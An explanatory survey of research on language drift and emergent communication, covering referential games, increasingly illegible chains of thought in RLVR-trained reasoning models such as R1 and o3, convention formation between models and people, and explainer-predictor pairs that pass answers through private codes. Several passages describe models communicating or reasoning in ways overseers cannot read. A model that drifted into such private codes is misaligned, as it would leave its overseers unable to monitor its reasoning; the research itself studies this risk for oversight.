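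Language models are trained under different pressures. Galke and Raviv note that the first stage of training these models rewards predicting text but not being understood. Only the later training on human ratings rewards something like communicative success. No part of the usual procedure penalizes length, and raters have tended to favor longer answers. Language models also have large vocabularies and can look back over a long text, so they lack the limits that produced stable words in Kottur and colleagues' game.

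Private codes might be less likely in a language model because it reads and writes with the same weights, while most of these experiments used separate networks for speaking and listening. But sharing a network may not be enough to prevent them. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which agents took turns at two roles but used a different code in each role for the same meanings. According to *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, such agents have separate codes and no common language.

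These experiments are weak evidence about whether a model that already writes English would abandon it, mainly because their networks started with random weights, which don't favor English over any other code. The networks were also tiny by current standards. Even for a model that starts with English, though, success at a task is no evidence that outsiders can read its messages. The code that worked on noise, the separate code for each object and the 29-symbol messages all came from players with near-perfect scores. Lazaridou and Baroni add that most experiments test agents only with their training partners, and so measure "how well they overfit their interlocutors".

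Lazaridou and colleagues' original study included an early test of whether teaching a speaker some English makes its messages understandable to people. The speaker alternated between playing the game and learning the names of 100 kinds of object. When the target was one of those kinds, it sent the correct name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. The researchers then trained such a speaker on other photographs, most of which didn't clearly show any of the named objects, and asked people to use its word to pick the target from two pictures. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the target was a stretch of sea, the speaker sent "dolphin" and all ten people picked the right picture, but a reader who had only the word would have expected a dolphin.

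## Does training move a model's English away from ours?

A speaker that sends "dolphin" for a stretch of sea has learned an English word but not quite its meaning. Even a speaker that starts with much better English can move away from ordinary human usage during training, a change called *language drift*. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied it in speakers that could already caption pictures and were then rewarded for winning a referential game.

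### Three kinds of drift

The pictures were simple computer-made scenes, many featuring two children called Mike and Jenny, and each had about six captions written by people. The speaker described one picture, and the listener had to tell it from a similar one. In the main experiments, the listener was a network that learned alongside the speaker. Afterwards, people replaced it as listeners and made 400 choices for each speaker.

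| How the speaker learned | Success with its training partner | Success with people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game rewards only, no English | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then game rewards | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the caption model | 79% | 69% |
| Game rewards for choosing among a fixed caption model's sentences | 92% | 81% |

Training with the game rewards raised the captioning speaker's success with its partner by 5 points but lowered its success with people by 16. People would have done better with the plain caption model, which had not been trained on the game and did not use the second picture.

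Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. *Structural drift* is a loss of grammar and fluency. The speaker in the third row, given a picture with a tent, wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Structural drift is easy to detect because an ordinary language model assigns such text a very low probability. The average log probability of this speaker's messages was −442, compared with about −9 for the plain caption model.

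In *semantic drift*, the sentence is still fluent but a word has changed its meaning. The speaker in the last row sometimes used "tree" for the ground, producing "the tent is in the tree". A model that scores how well a sentence fits a picture gave this speaker's messages an average of −8.8, only slightly below the plain caption model's −7.7. People were also slightly better at choosing between two pictures with this speaker than with the plain caption model. An occasional wrong word does little harm in that task, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know where the tent was.

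*Pragmatic drift* is a gap between what the speaker expects a message to convey and what a person takes from it. To isolate it, the researchers allowed a speaker to send only captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was good English and true. One message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures. People could only guess which was the target, yet the trained listener chose correctly. To the speaker and listener, the sentence might have meant that Mike's hat was yellow, or that the target was the darker picture.

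When training changed only the speaker's choice of caption, the partner succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change how both networks processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The four-point loss is small, but no check on the text alone would have found it, because none of the sentences were false or ungrammatical. People also form pacts about what words mean, sometimes within one conversation, but both parties know what was agreed, unlike an overseer who reads messages meant for a training partner.

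### When the writer is also the reader

A reasoning model is both speaker and listener, since it reads the chain of thought it writes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program rewards the model if its final answer is right, whether or not anyone else could follow the reasoning.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without first showing it examples of readable reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's text was hard to read and mixed several languages, which the developers attributed to the base model's training on many languages, chiefly English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, they first trained on thousands of conversational examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, quotes their finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation"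 in performance.

Mixing languages is at most a mild form of drift. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, point out that bilingual people do it too. In 2025, Arun Jose reported stranger cases, in which stretches of apparent nonsense appeared inside otherwise valid reasoning. One example from R1 includes the words "Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern". When Jose removed the illegible passages, performance fell considerably, which suggested that the models were using text that people couldn't read.

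Part of this result has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's test of R1 with the same code but on a different company's servers. R1 attempts 100 hard science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scores its reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. The average score was 4.3 on the original servers and 2.3 on the new ones, where no attempt scored above 5. Wrong answers also fell from 40% to 29%, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. The gibberish therefore seems to have come from a badly configured server. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the original paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but still defended the results suggesting that models make some use of illegible text.

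If accuracy falls when a passage is removed, that shows only that the passage was better than nothing. A readable passage might have helped as much or more, and the rerun suggests that for R1 it would have. Jose replied that illegible text can help a model even if legible text would help it more, and that it is worrying if a model can use text better than people can monitor it. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that models reason well because they have moved away from English.

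### Odd words in newer models

The reasoning of OpenAI's o3 included strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", which a faulty server can't explain. Much of the evidence appears in the 2026 debate under the post *The unintelligibility is ours*. The word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in o3's reasoning as in web text. In GPT-5.3-Codex, a later OpenAI model, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, about 34 times the rate for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context.

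Participants disagreed about whether reinforcement learning moves a model's English away from ours by default. One of them, who had helped analyze o3, said that odd usages became more common as the model trained for capability, whereas the extreme repetitions appeared almost entirely after later safety training. On this view, companies whose models reason in clear English have probably trained the reasoning directly to look that way. Nostalgebraist answered that the reasoning of models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other developers reads much more like ordinary English, although some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. o3 might then be the exception, perhaps because of an unlucky starting point. Nostalgebraist also objected that no observation could disprove a theory that attributes every legible model to an undisclosed intervention.

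This is a good objection, but the other side can fairly reply that companies rarely publish what they did to a model's reasoning. There is strong evidence that some models drift, but only weak evidence that all models do unless someone prevents it. Drift is also hard to measure. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes difficulties in reproducing the behavior in open models and the limits of using a model to grade legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead tested how well weaker models could follow 99,528 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, and found that strong models' reasoning was relatively hard to follow. But weaker models may also fail to follow good English about a hard problem.

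Some unusual text is only shorthand. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote to itself while playing puzzle games that came without instructions. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, the changes the model planned to make to the lengths of two colored mechanisms. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites these notes as an example of a model's "private dialect", but anyone with the game in front of them can work out most of what they mean. The notes also reveal little about the reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden. Astra's best score was 62.7% when only its notes carried over and 99.9% when its hidden reasoning did too. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence of messages concealed in the model's written reasoning.

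### Drift as a distance from human text

Sullivan and Koller try to establish when drift can happen at all. They treat a model π as a set of probabilities. For each question *x*, it gives some probability to every combination of a chain of thought *z* and an answer *y*. P stands for the corresponding probabilities for people. Drift is then the average, over questions, of

the sum over all *z* and *y* of P(*z*, *y* | *x*) × log [ P(*z*, *y* | *x*) / π(*z*, *y* | *x*) ].

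This is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from people to the model, the same kind of quantity as the co-adaptation loss that Rita and colleagues derived. It is zero when the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows as the model becomes less likely to produce what people write. If a model writes like a person half the time and produces nonsense otherwise, it is half as likely as people are to produce any given human text, and the drift is log 2, or 0.69. If it writes nonsense 99 times out of 100, the drift is log 100, or 4.6. Nobody can calculate P for real language, but the proofs require only that it exists.

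The first theorem concerns RLVR with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Sullivan and Koller define a training run as any series of models whose expected reward never falls, and they prove that drift over such a run has no upper limit. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but only after writing the chain of thought a person would be least likely to write. Mixing more and more of this model into the original raises the reward, while the drift grows without bound.

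The second theorem concerns *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples, including their reasoning. Here a run is any series of models in which each fits the examples at least as well as the one before. The theorem assumes that any text a person might write has some chance of appearing among the examples. A model that stopped producing such texts would then fit the examples badly, so there is a finite limit on how far it can drift.

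The objectives do differ in what they allow, but we can't infer from that what a training algorithm will do. A finite ceiling can also be very high. If the examples make a single human text a million times rarer than it is among people, the ceiling in the proof is at least about a million, on a scale where near-constant nonsense scores 4.6. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular supervised run may drift further than a particular RLVR run. They also cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the model it started from.

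### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

That tendency led to a more specific hypothesis. If a model can already do a task, RLVR only has to make its existing behavior more reliable, so its language should stay the same. But when a task is new to the model, it has to discover new behavior, and it may develop new ways of writing in the process.

The test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and three small models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Each model went through both kinds of training five times, from different random seeds. The untrained models didn't stop after answering, but went on to invent and answer further questions. If either a correct first answer or a correct last answer counts, Qwen could already solve 61% of the problems, so the task was familiar to it. Llama solved 8% and Gemma 3%.

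Sullivan and Koller couldn't measure drift directly, so they measured legibility. Three small assistant models read the opening of a chain of thought, without seeing the question, and predicted the answer its writer would give. In a second test, the readers were models from the other runs of the writer's training. In the last two columns, a negative number means RLVR text was harder to follow than supervised text from a model of similar accuracy.

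| Model | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility gap, outside readers | Legibility gap, sibling readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama (1 billion parameters) | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma (1 billion) | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen (1.5 billion) | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The results fit the hypothesis, since RLVR text was harder to follow for the two models the task was new to and about as easy for the one already familiar with it. Sullivan and Koller think the sibling results suggest that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma developed its own way of writing. If so, an overseer couldn't rely on a second model with the same training to understand the first one's reasoning.

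However, the scores compare the RLVR models with the supervised models instead of with the models before training. The supervised models were trained on human solutions to problems of exactly this kind, so some of the gap may come from supervised training making the text clearer rather than from RLVR making it worse. Shared examples would also make the supervised siblings write alike, and so be easier for one another to read. The familiar task covers only one model and one set of problems, and that model differs in size from the other two and is far more accurate.

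The sample texts also show that this drift was mild. In one problem, the task is to find the price of grooming a dog after a discount. After RLVR, Llama wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", when $100 was the price of the grooming, and then reached the right answer of $70. A person can easily follow this wording, which may be semantic drift, like the use of "tree" for "ground", or just the clumsy writing of a very small model.

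### Does a limit on drift limit performance?

The third theorem, which has the most alarming interpretation, is that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't constrain language drift without harming performance, and that advancing the frontier with RLVR means accepting increasing drift.

The proof starts with the best possible model, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct and so gives every other answer a probability of zero. By assumption, people give every answer some probability, if only by mistake, so the best model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift therefore earns less reward than the best model, and mixing in a little of the best model raises its reward.

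This argument does not depend on how the reasoning reads. Suppose people are asked what four tickets cost at $9 each. They write one correct solution 90% of the time and one with a slip 10% of the time, both in plain English. Suppose also that every answer a model writes is one of these two texts.

| How often the model writes the correct solution | Drift |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 |
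| 99.9% | 0.37 |
| 99.9999% | 1.06 |
| 100% | infinite |

This model writes only words that a person would have written, but at 99.9999% accuracy its drift is higher than the 0.69 scored by the model that writes nonsense half the time. Its drift rises because it has stopped making human mistakes. In the limit, drift is infinite for any deterministic model, however readable. The table also shows that, under the theorem, allowing more drift permits little extra accuracy. A drift limit of 0.14 already permits 99% accuracy, so removing the limit can add only one percentage point.

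Sullivan and Koller recognize part of this problem. They acknowledge that the drift in the theorem can lie entirely in the answers, with the reasoning unchanged, but argue that this would still count as drift. On a problem that people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to follow wrong arguments with right answers, so its words could no longer have their usual meaning. But the model could instead write what people write on the rare occasions when they succeed. If one person in a thousand solves a problem, a model that gives that person's solution 99% of the time has a drift of about 4.6, the same as a model that writes nonsense 99 times out of 100.

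The theorem shows that a model can't be more reliable than people while keeping the same distribution of answers, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning must become harder to read. In the idealized setting of the proof, a model could earn the highest possible reward using only chains of thought that people write when they get the answer right. A real network might not be able to find such a chain for a hard problem, or might find a cryptic one sooner. The theorem doesn't rule out either possibility because it places no limit on what a model can compute. It therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance somewhat, although Sullivan and Koller suggest that it might.

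The measure also misses some of what an overseer cares about. It averages over texts that people would write, so it penalizes a model for leaving these out but barely changes when the model adds strange ones. A model that writes nonsense 1% of the time and otherwise writes just like a person has a drift of 0.01, even if the nonsense comes at the moments that matter most.

Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem, but other experiments bear on the practical question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a case in which rewarding a small model only for accuracy made it stop keeping to one language altogether. A reward for consistency fixed this without reducing accuracy. Jiao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and measured how surprising its reasoning was to a copy of the model from before training. With ordinary RLVR, the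 model solved 55.6% of the problems within four attempts. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model made the reasoning about 12% less surprising but reduced the success rate to 50.2%.

Two other results count against reading that as the trade-off the theorem describes. Stopping ordinary training earlier made the reasoning just as unsurprising, and the model still solved 53.1%. When the original copy took turns with the model in writing each solution during training, the reasoning was about 9% less surprising and the model solved 54.9%, which is within the margin of error of ordinary RLVR. So the size of the loss depended heavily on how the researchers limited drift.

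Jiao and colleagues also looked at which words ordinary RLVR had made more common. The ones they could interpret were mostly headings, bold labels and horizontal rules. These count as drift under any statistical measure of distance from the original model, but they don't stop anyone from reading the text.

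## Do language models form conventions that people can follow?

Training changes a model's weights, so drift in its language carries over from one conversation to the next. Speakers can also change how they use words within a single conversation. Psychologists study this with *tangrams*, figures that are made of triangles and other simple shapes and have no agreed names. In a *repeated reference game*, the same figures keep coming up as targets. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a figure is first called "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" and later "the dinosaur".

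### How people settle on a name

*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) counts a pair as having formed a convention when its descriptions are accurate, stable and different from the ones it began with. Psychologists call a temporary agreement of this kind between particular partners a *conceptual pact*. In *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025), 151 pairs of people formed such pacts, which carried over to figures they had never discussed. People therefore seem to learn something about how their partner sees the figures, as well as names for them.

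*From partners to populations* (2021) explains the shortening with an RSA speaker who is unsure how the listener will interpret each message. Suppose a message's score is the log of the listener's expected accuracy, minus 0.1 per word. At first the speaker expects the listener to pick the right figure 90% of the time after "an ice skater with one leg raised", but only 40% of the time after "skater". The long message scores log 0.9 − 0.7 = −0.81 and the short one scores log 0.4 − 0.1 = −1.02, so the speaker uses the long one. Once the listener has learned what "skater" refers to and picks the right figure 90% of the time, the short message scores −0.21 and the speaker switches to it. Without the length penalty, the two messages would tie at that point, and the speaker would have no reason to shorten anything.

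### People, models and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies, and pairs of one person and GPT-5. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams and played 50 rounds, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The partners took turns as speaker. The speaker sent one description, the listener chose a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. The instructions didn't tell people whether their partner was a person or a model.

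| Pair | Accuracy, first block → last | Words per description, first block → last | Descriptions based on an analogy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 | 68% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 | 5% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | about 30 in the last block | 24% |

The model pairs ended up more accurate than the human pairs, and their wording was more stable from block to block. But they hardly shortened their descriptions, which is what one would expect of speakers for whom longer descriptions take no extra effort. People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed shapes and their positions, sometimes adding an analogy.

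In the first block, two copies of GPT-5 communicated barely better than GPT-5 and a person did, so the copies' advantage came from what they learned during the game. They learned quickly, reaching 86% by the second block.

Jones and colleagues found that when GPT-5's listener was a person, it didn't reliably reuse more of a description that had worked the last time. Speakers in every other combination did, and this difference may have held the mixed pairs back. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. Because the partners took turns, the 70% combines how well people understood GPT-5 with how well GPT-5 understood people, and an overseer mainly needs to know the first.

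### Human-sounding messages

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short, and shorten them further as the game went on. They had developed this prompt by having two copies of GPT-5 play the game and adjusting the instructions until the messages resembled people's. The description of one figure went from "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts and triangles to just "leaping dancer".

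The new prompt closed the gap in length, and 59% of the people who played with it thought it was a person, compared with 12% for the ordinary version. Accuracy in mixed pairs rose somewhat but stayed well below that of human pairs, and the partners' wording overlapped less. But two copies of GPT-5 using the same prompt were brief, consistent and highly accurate, so a test on model pairs alone would have suggested that the prompt worked.

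Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need "shared interpretative biases", meaning similar habits in deciding what a description refers to. This fits the results, since neither length nor style can explain the remaining gap. But they didn't measure those habits directly, which they could have done, for example, by asking people and GPT-5 separately which figure looks most like a leaping dancer.

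### Why another experiment found the opposite

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models got worse with practice. In each pair, the speaker described 12 photographs of baskets, and the listener had to put them in the right order. The partners could chat freely and kept the same roles for four rounds. The model was GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

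Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80% to over 90%, while model pairs' accuracy fell from 92% to 77%. Model pairs used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points a round, compared with about 5 for model pairs. Some of this loss was unrelated to conventions, because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would mislead any listener.

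The two experiments differed in their pictures, models, roles and prompts, and in whether the partners could chat. Members of both teams then investigated the conflicting results together in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026). Pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 played 40 games with the baskets. Some prompts called for the speaker to be concise but informative, and others required one or two words in later rounds.

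With the milder prompt, both models stayed wordy. With the blunt one, GPT-5.5 used 76% fewer words overall. Its descriptions of all 12 baskets together shrank from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the last, and accuracy was still 97.5%. The two original experiments are therefore more consistent than they seemed, because models can shorten their descriptions when told to but don't do so on their own.

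The difference in accuracy probably comes from whether the model kept the pictures from earlier rounds. In the first basket experiment, it kept the text, including its own descriptions, but not the pictures of the baskets. The joint experiment kept the pictures, and accuracy stayed high with both prompts. But that experiment also changed other parts of the set-up, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures.

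Model pairs don't always improve, even with tangrams. *TRACE* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs went from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while pairs of agents drawn from five leading models formed no comparable conventions. The joint basket experiment had no human listeners, so it doesn't show whether a person would have understood GPT-5.5's shorter labels, such as "bunny red eye".

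### Is the wording meant for this partner?

Two speakers may use the same words because they agreed on them, or because both would have used those words anyway. Wang and colleagues separated these explanations by creating artificial pairs, matching a round from one game with a round from another in which different partners had described the same figure at a similar stage. Both sides of each artificial pair had experience with the figure but no history together. If real partners share wording because of their history, the artificial pairs should share much less.

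Roughly one in five turns in real human conversations contained an expression that both partners used. The odds of such a turn were nearly seven times higher than in artificial pairs, whose members had never interacted. For GPT-5, the average share of such turns was 97.9% in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones, so copies that had never interacted shared expressions about as often as copies that had played together.

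This is good evidence that most of the shared wording comes from the model itself, but weaker evidence that none of it comes from the partner. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, so almost any two of its turns would share an expression. With scores this close to 100%, the measure had little room to show an effect of history. A second measure, the amount of shared material in each round, did show a modest difference in the middle of the games.

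Jones and colleagues' model pairs must have learned something from their history to go from 56% to 99%. But what they learned may not have been private to the pair. Another copy of GPT-5 that received the same feedback might have revised its descriptions in the same way.

### Codes that models make up as they play

Models can also develop arbitrary codes without any change to their weights. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play a version of Lewis's game for 200 rounds. The sender had to identify one of eight objects, such as a small red circle, using only short strings of letters. The receiver chose among four objects, so guessing would score 25%. Both agents could see the last 20 rounds, and in some games each also kept a private notebook.

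| Possible messages | Accuracy with a notebook | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 76% | 58% |

With only eight messages, each object needs its own message, and the agents rarely recovered if they used one message for two objects early on. Spare messages made this mistake easier to fix. Without a notebook, agents lost track of conventions as the number of possible messages grew. These averages come from eight games per cell in the first row and three in the others, so the differences are only suggestive.

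The notebooks could help an overseer read the code, but they aren't always reliable. One sender wrote "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square", which anyone can use as a dictionary. But its partner had memorized a list of whole messages, so the sender's notes didn't describe how the partner read the code. Some senders also reused an established message for a different object later in the game, which would make an old copy of the dictionary misleading. In another set-up, the program compiled a public table of the messages that had worked. With 27 possible messages, the agents that used this table scored 83%, the highest of the five kinds of memory tested, so making the code public doesn't seem to have hurt their performance.

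### What copies of a model have in common

*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) compared how well people and models understood the same messages. GPT-4o described one of ten invented flags, and one of 15 people or a model had to find it. When GPT-4o used up to five words of ordinary English, people were right 85% of the time and another copy of GPT-4o was right 97% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to invent a concise language and describe the flag in one word. People then scored 43% and the other copy 71%, though neither had seen the invented dictionary. The three other models averaged about 40%.

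The two copies of GPT-4o had not agreed on a code beforehand. The invented words are often made from pieces of English, such as "Trianglora" for a triangle with a sunburst at the top. A reader that would have coined similar words has a better chance of guessing what they mean. GPT-4o was also the best reader of ordinary English, so general skill probably accounts for some of its lead, but its lead over people grew from 12 points with ordinary English to 28 with invented words.

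The basket experiments with different models suggest the same conclusion. When Zeng, Li and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, the pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, but the researchers ran each combination at most twice.

So these experiments provide more evidence that partners share a way of seeing and naming things than that they develop private codes. This gives an overseer little reassurance. Testing a message on a fresh listener can expose a code known only to one pair, but another copy of the same model will have the same habits as the speaker, so the listener should be a person or at least a different model.

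People can also pick up a model's habits. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups describe a single tangram over 40 rounds. In each round, everyone wrote a description, then saw a random partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Agreement was 8% higher than in all-human groups when one member in eight was a model, and 23% lower when a third were. When three quarters were models, agreement was again slightly above the all-human level, but the descriptions followed the models' style. Analogies made up 80% of the final descriptions in the groups with the fewest models and 5% in the groups with the most, as words like "triangle" replaced words like "rabbit". Because the game rewarded similar wording and nobody had to find the figure from a description, the study shows that people will come to write like the models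 around them, but not that they understand the models any better.

Mixed pairs sometimes succeed. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) report that people and language models together built artificial vocabularies that worked reliably and were closer to those made by people than to those made by models. Made-up words may be easier to agree on because neither side has an established use for them.

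### Training speakers to be brief

Developers can also train models to form conventions. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, used 2,000 television scripts, in which characters often refer to something at length the first time and more briefly later. They trained models to prefer the full version for the first mention and the brief version for later ones. In a game about everyday objects, a trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26% over six repetitions, and a trained Llama model by 14%. Accuracy rose as the messages got shorter.

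The listener in these games was GPT-4o-mini. Hua and colleagues justify this choice partly with a pilot study in which a model listener performed about as well as people, but the speakers in that study were people. A model that matches people at reading human messages may still be better than they are at reading another model's messages, as GPT-4o was with the flags.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, also trained a speaker with a model listener but tested it with people. The speaker wrote four descriptions of each target, and the listener guessed the target from each one. Training then favored the shortest successful description over longer ones and ones that failed. With human listeners, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, messages became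 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to the untrained ones.

Both parts of the reward, for success and for brevity, were necessary. When a speaker was rewarded only for brevity, a model listener guessed almost at random. A speaker rewarded only for success did not shorten its messages, but people understood it better than the speaker rewarded for both. An overseer with time to read might well prefer the longer messages.

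This is the best evidence that a speaker trained with a model listener can learn conventions that people follow. Jones and colleagues' human-sounding prompt, by contrast, failed. The listener probably made the difference. Vaduguru and colleagues first trained it on descriptions written by people, then kept it fixed while the speaker learned, so the two couldn't drift towards new meanings together. Their task was also easier, with four pictures to choose from instead of ten, and people were always the listeners. A developer who wants to replace people with a model listener could test the substitute by giving the model and people the same messages from the trained speaker, including late ones that depend on the history of the game, and comparing which pictures they choose.

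## What happens when an explainer is trained with its own reader?

Many explanation systems lack the protection of a fixed listener because their developers train the explainer and its reader together and reward both for the same success. Some of the clearest examples are text classifiers that must show which words they relied on.

### Words that give away the answer

In a design that Tao Lei and colleagues published in 2016, a network called the *generator* selects a few words from a text as the *rationale*, and a second network, the *predictor*, classifies the text from the rationale alone. Both networks learn from whether the predictor gets the answer right. The predictor never receives the rest of the text, so it seems that the rationale must contain the reasons for the answer.

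*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) shows how a generator and predictor trained together can classify reviews correctly using rationales that tell a person nothing. Suppose the generator can already tell whether a review is positive. It could select the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would always be right just by detecting where the word came from, while a person reading the rationale might see only "the". In effect, the generator has made the decision itself and passed it on in a private code. Selecting a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones would work just as well.

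Yu and colleagues found signs of such a code in rationales for reviews of how beers look. They penalized rationales that used more than a fifth of the words or more than three separate pieces. Under these penalties, the 2016 method tended to select color words. One positive review praised a beer's "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam that clings to the glass), but the rationale was only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the color, so the two networks could have divided the color words into a positive set and a negative set. The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 82.3% for a classifier that read the whole review. This evidence is only suggestive, because color may matter to some drinkers.

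The researchers got stronger evidence from a further experiment, in which they built a generator that first classifies the full text and then uses its answer to help select words. They also trained a separate classifier on the words the generator left out. If a rationale contains the real reasons, this classifier should do poorly.

| What selected the words | Accuracy from the selected words | Accuracy from the leftover words |
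| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| The 2016 generator | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| A generator that sees its own answer | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a third player | 85.3% | 73.6% |

A classifier that read the full reviews scored 87.1%. The predictor did about as well from roughly eight words per review when the generator that selected them had access to its own answer. But the leftover words were more informative than those left over from a random selection, so the generator can't have been picking out the evidence. In a related set of reviews, people had marked the relevant sentences. Giving the generator access to its answer raised the predictor's accuracy from 82% to 87%, but the share of selected words that came from the marked sentences fell from 86% to 68%.

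The third player in the last row is a network that tries to classify the text from the leftover words. The generator gets a higher reward when this network fails, so training pushes it to put the evidence into the rationale. With the third player, the share of words from the marked sentences rose back to 86%. People who saw only the leftover words guessed the sentiment correctly 58% of the time, slightly less often than with the 2016 method (63.5%).

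Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale achieves the best possible score if it is sufficient for the answer, is brief and leaves little useful information in the words it omits. Such a rationale could still contain a code alongside the evidence, but a human reader would at least have the evidence. In practice, the rationales omitted much of the evidence. A classifier given only the omitted words still scored 73.6%, where guessing would give about 50%.

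### An explainer and a layperson

In Yu and colleagues' game, the explanation is part of the classifier. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) starts from a finished classifier and adds two models. The *explainer* selects words from the text, and the *layperson* guesses the classifier's answer from them, whether or not that answer is correct. The *communication success rate* is the share of texts on which the layperson's guess matches the classifier's answer.

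When they trained the explainer and layperson together, they took several precautions against what they call trivial protocols:

- The layperson was a simple model. A more powerful one might do well even with bad explanations.
- The explainer could not select any of 127 very common words, such as "the".
- By the end of training, the explainer saw the classifier's answer for only 20% of the texts.
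- The explainer also had to predict the classifier's internal representation of the text, which should push it to follow how the classifier reached its answer.

They then had people take the layperson's role on 200 texts from each of two tasks. In the first, the classifier decided whether a film review was positive. In the second, it decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and people saw the whole second sentence and selected words from the first in jumbled order. For comparison, another explainer selected the words the classifier had weighted most heavily.

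| Task and explainer | Model layperson | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, most heavily weighted words | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Film reviews, explainer trained with the layperson | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Sentence pairs, most heavily weighted words | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, explainer trained with the layperson | 93.5% | 58.0% |

Of all the explanations tested, those from joint training worked best for the model on both film reviews and sentence pairs. For people, they worked best on film reviews but worst on sentence pairs. One likely reason is that English has words that signal whether a review is positive, such as "good" and "bad", so the easiest code for the two models to learn was one people also know. No word in a sentence about a man playing a guitar conventionally means "contradiction", so the models had to make up their own code.

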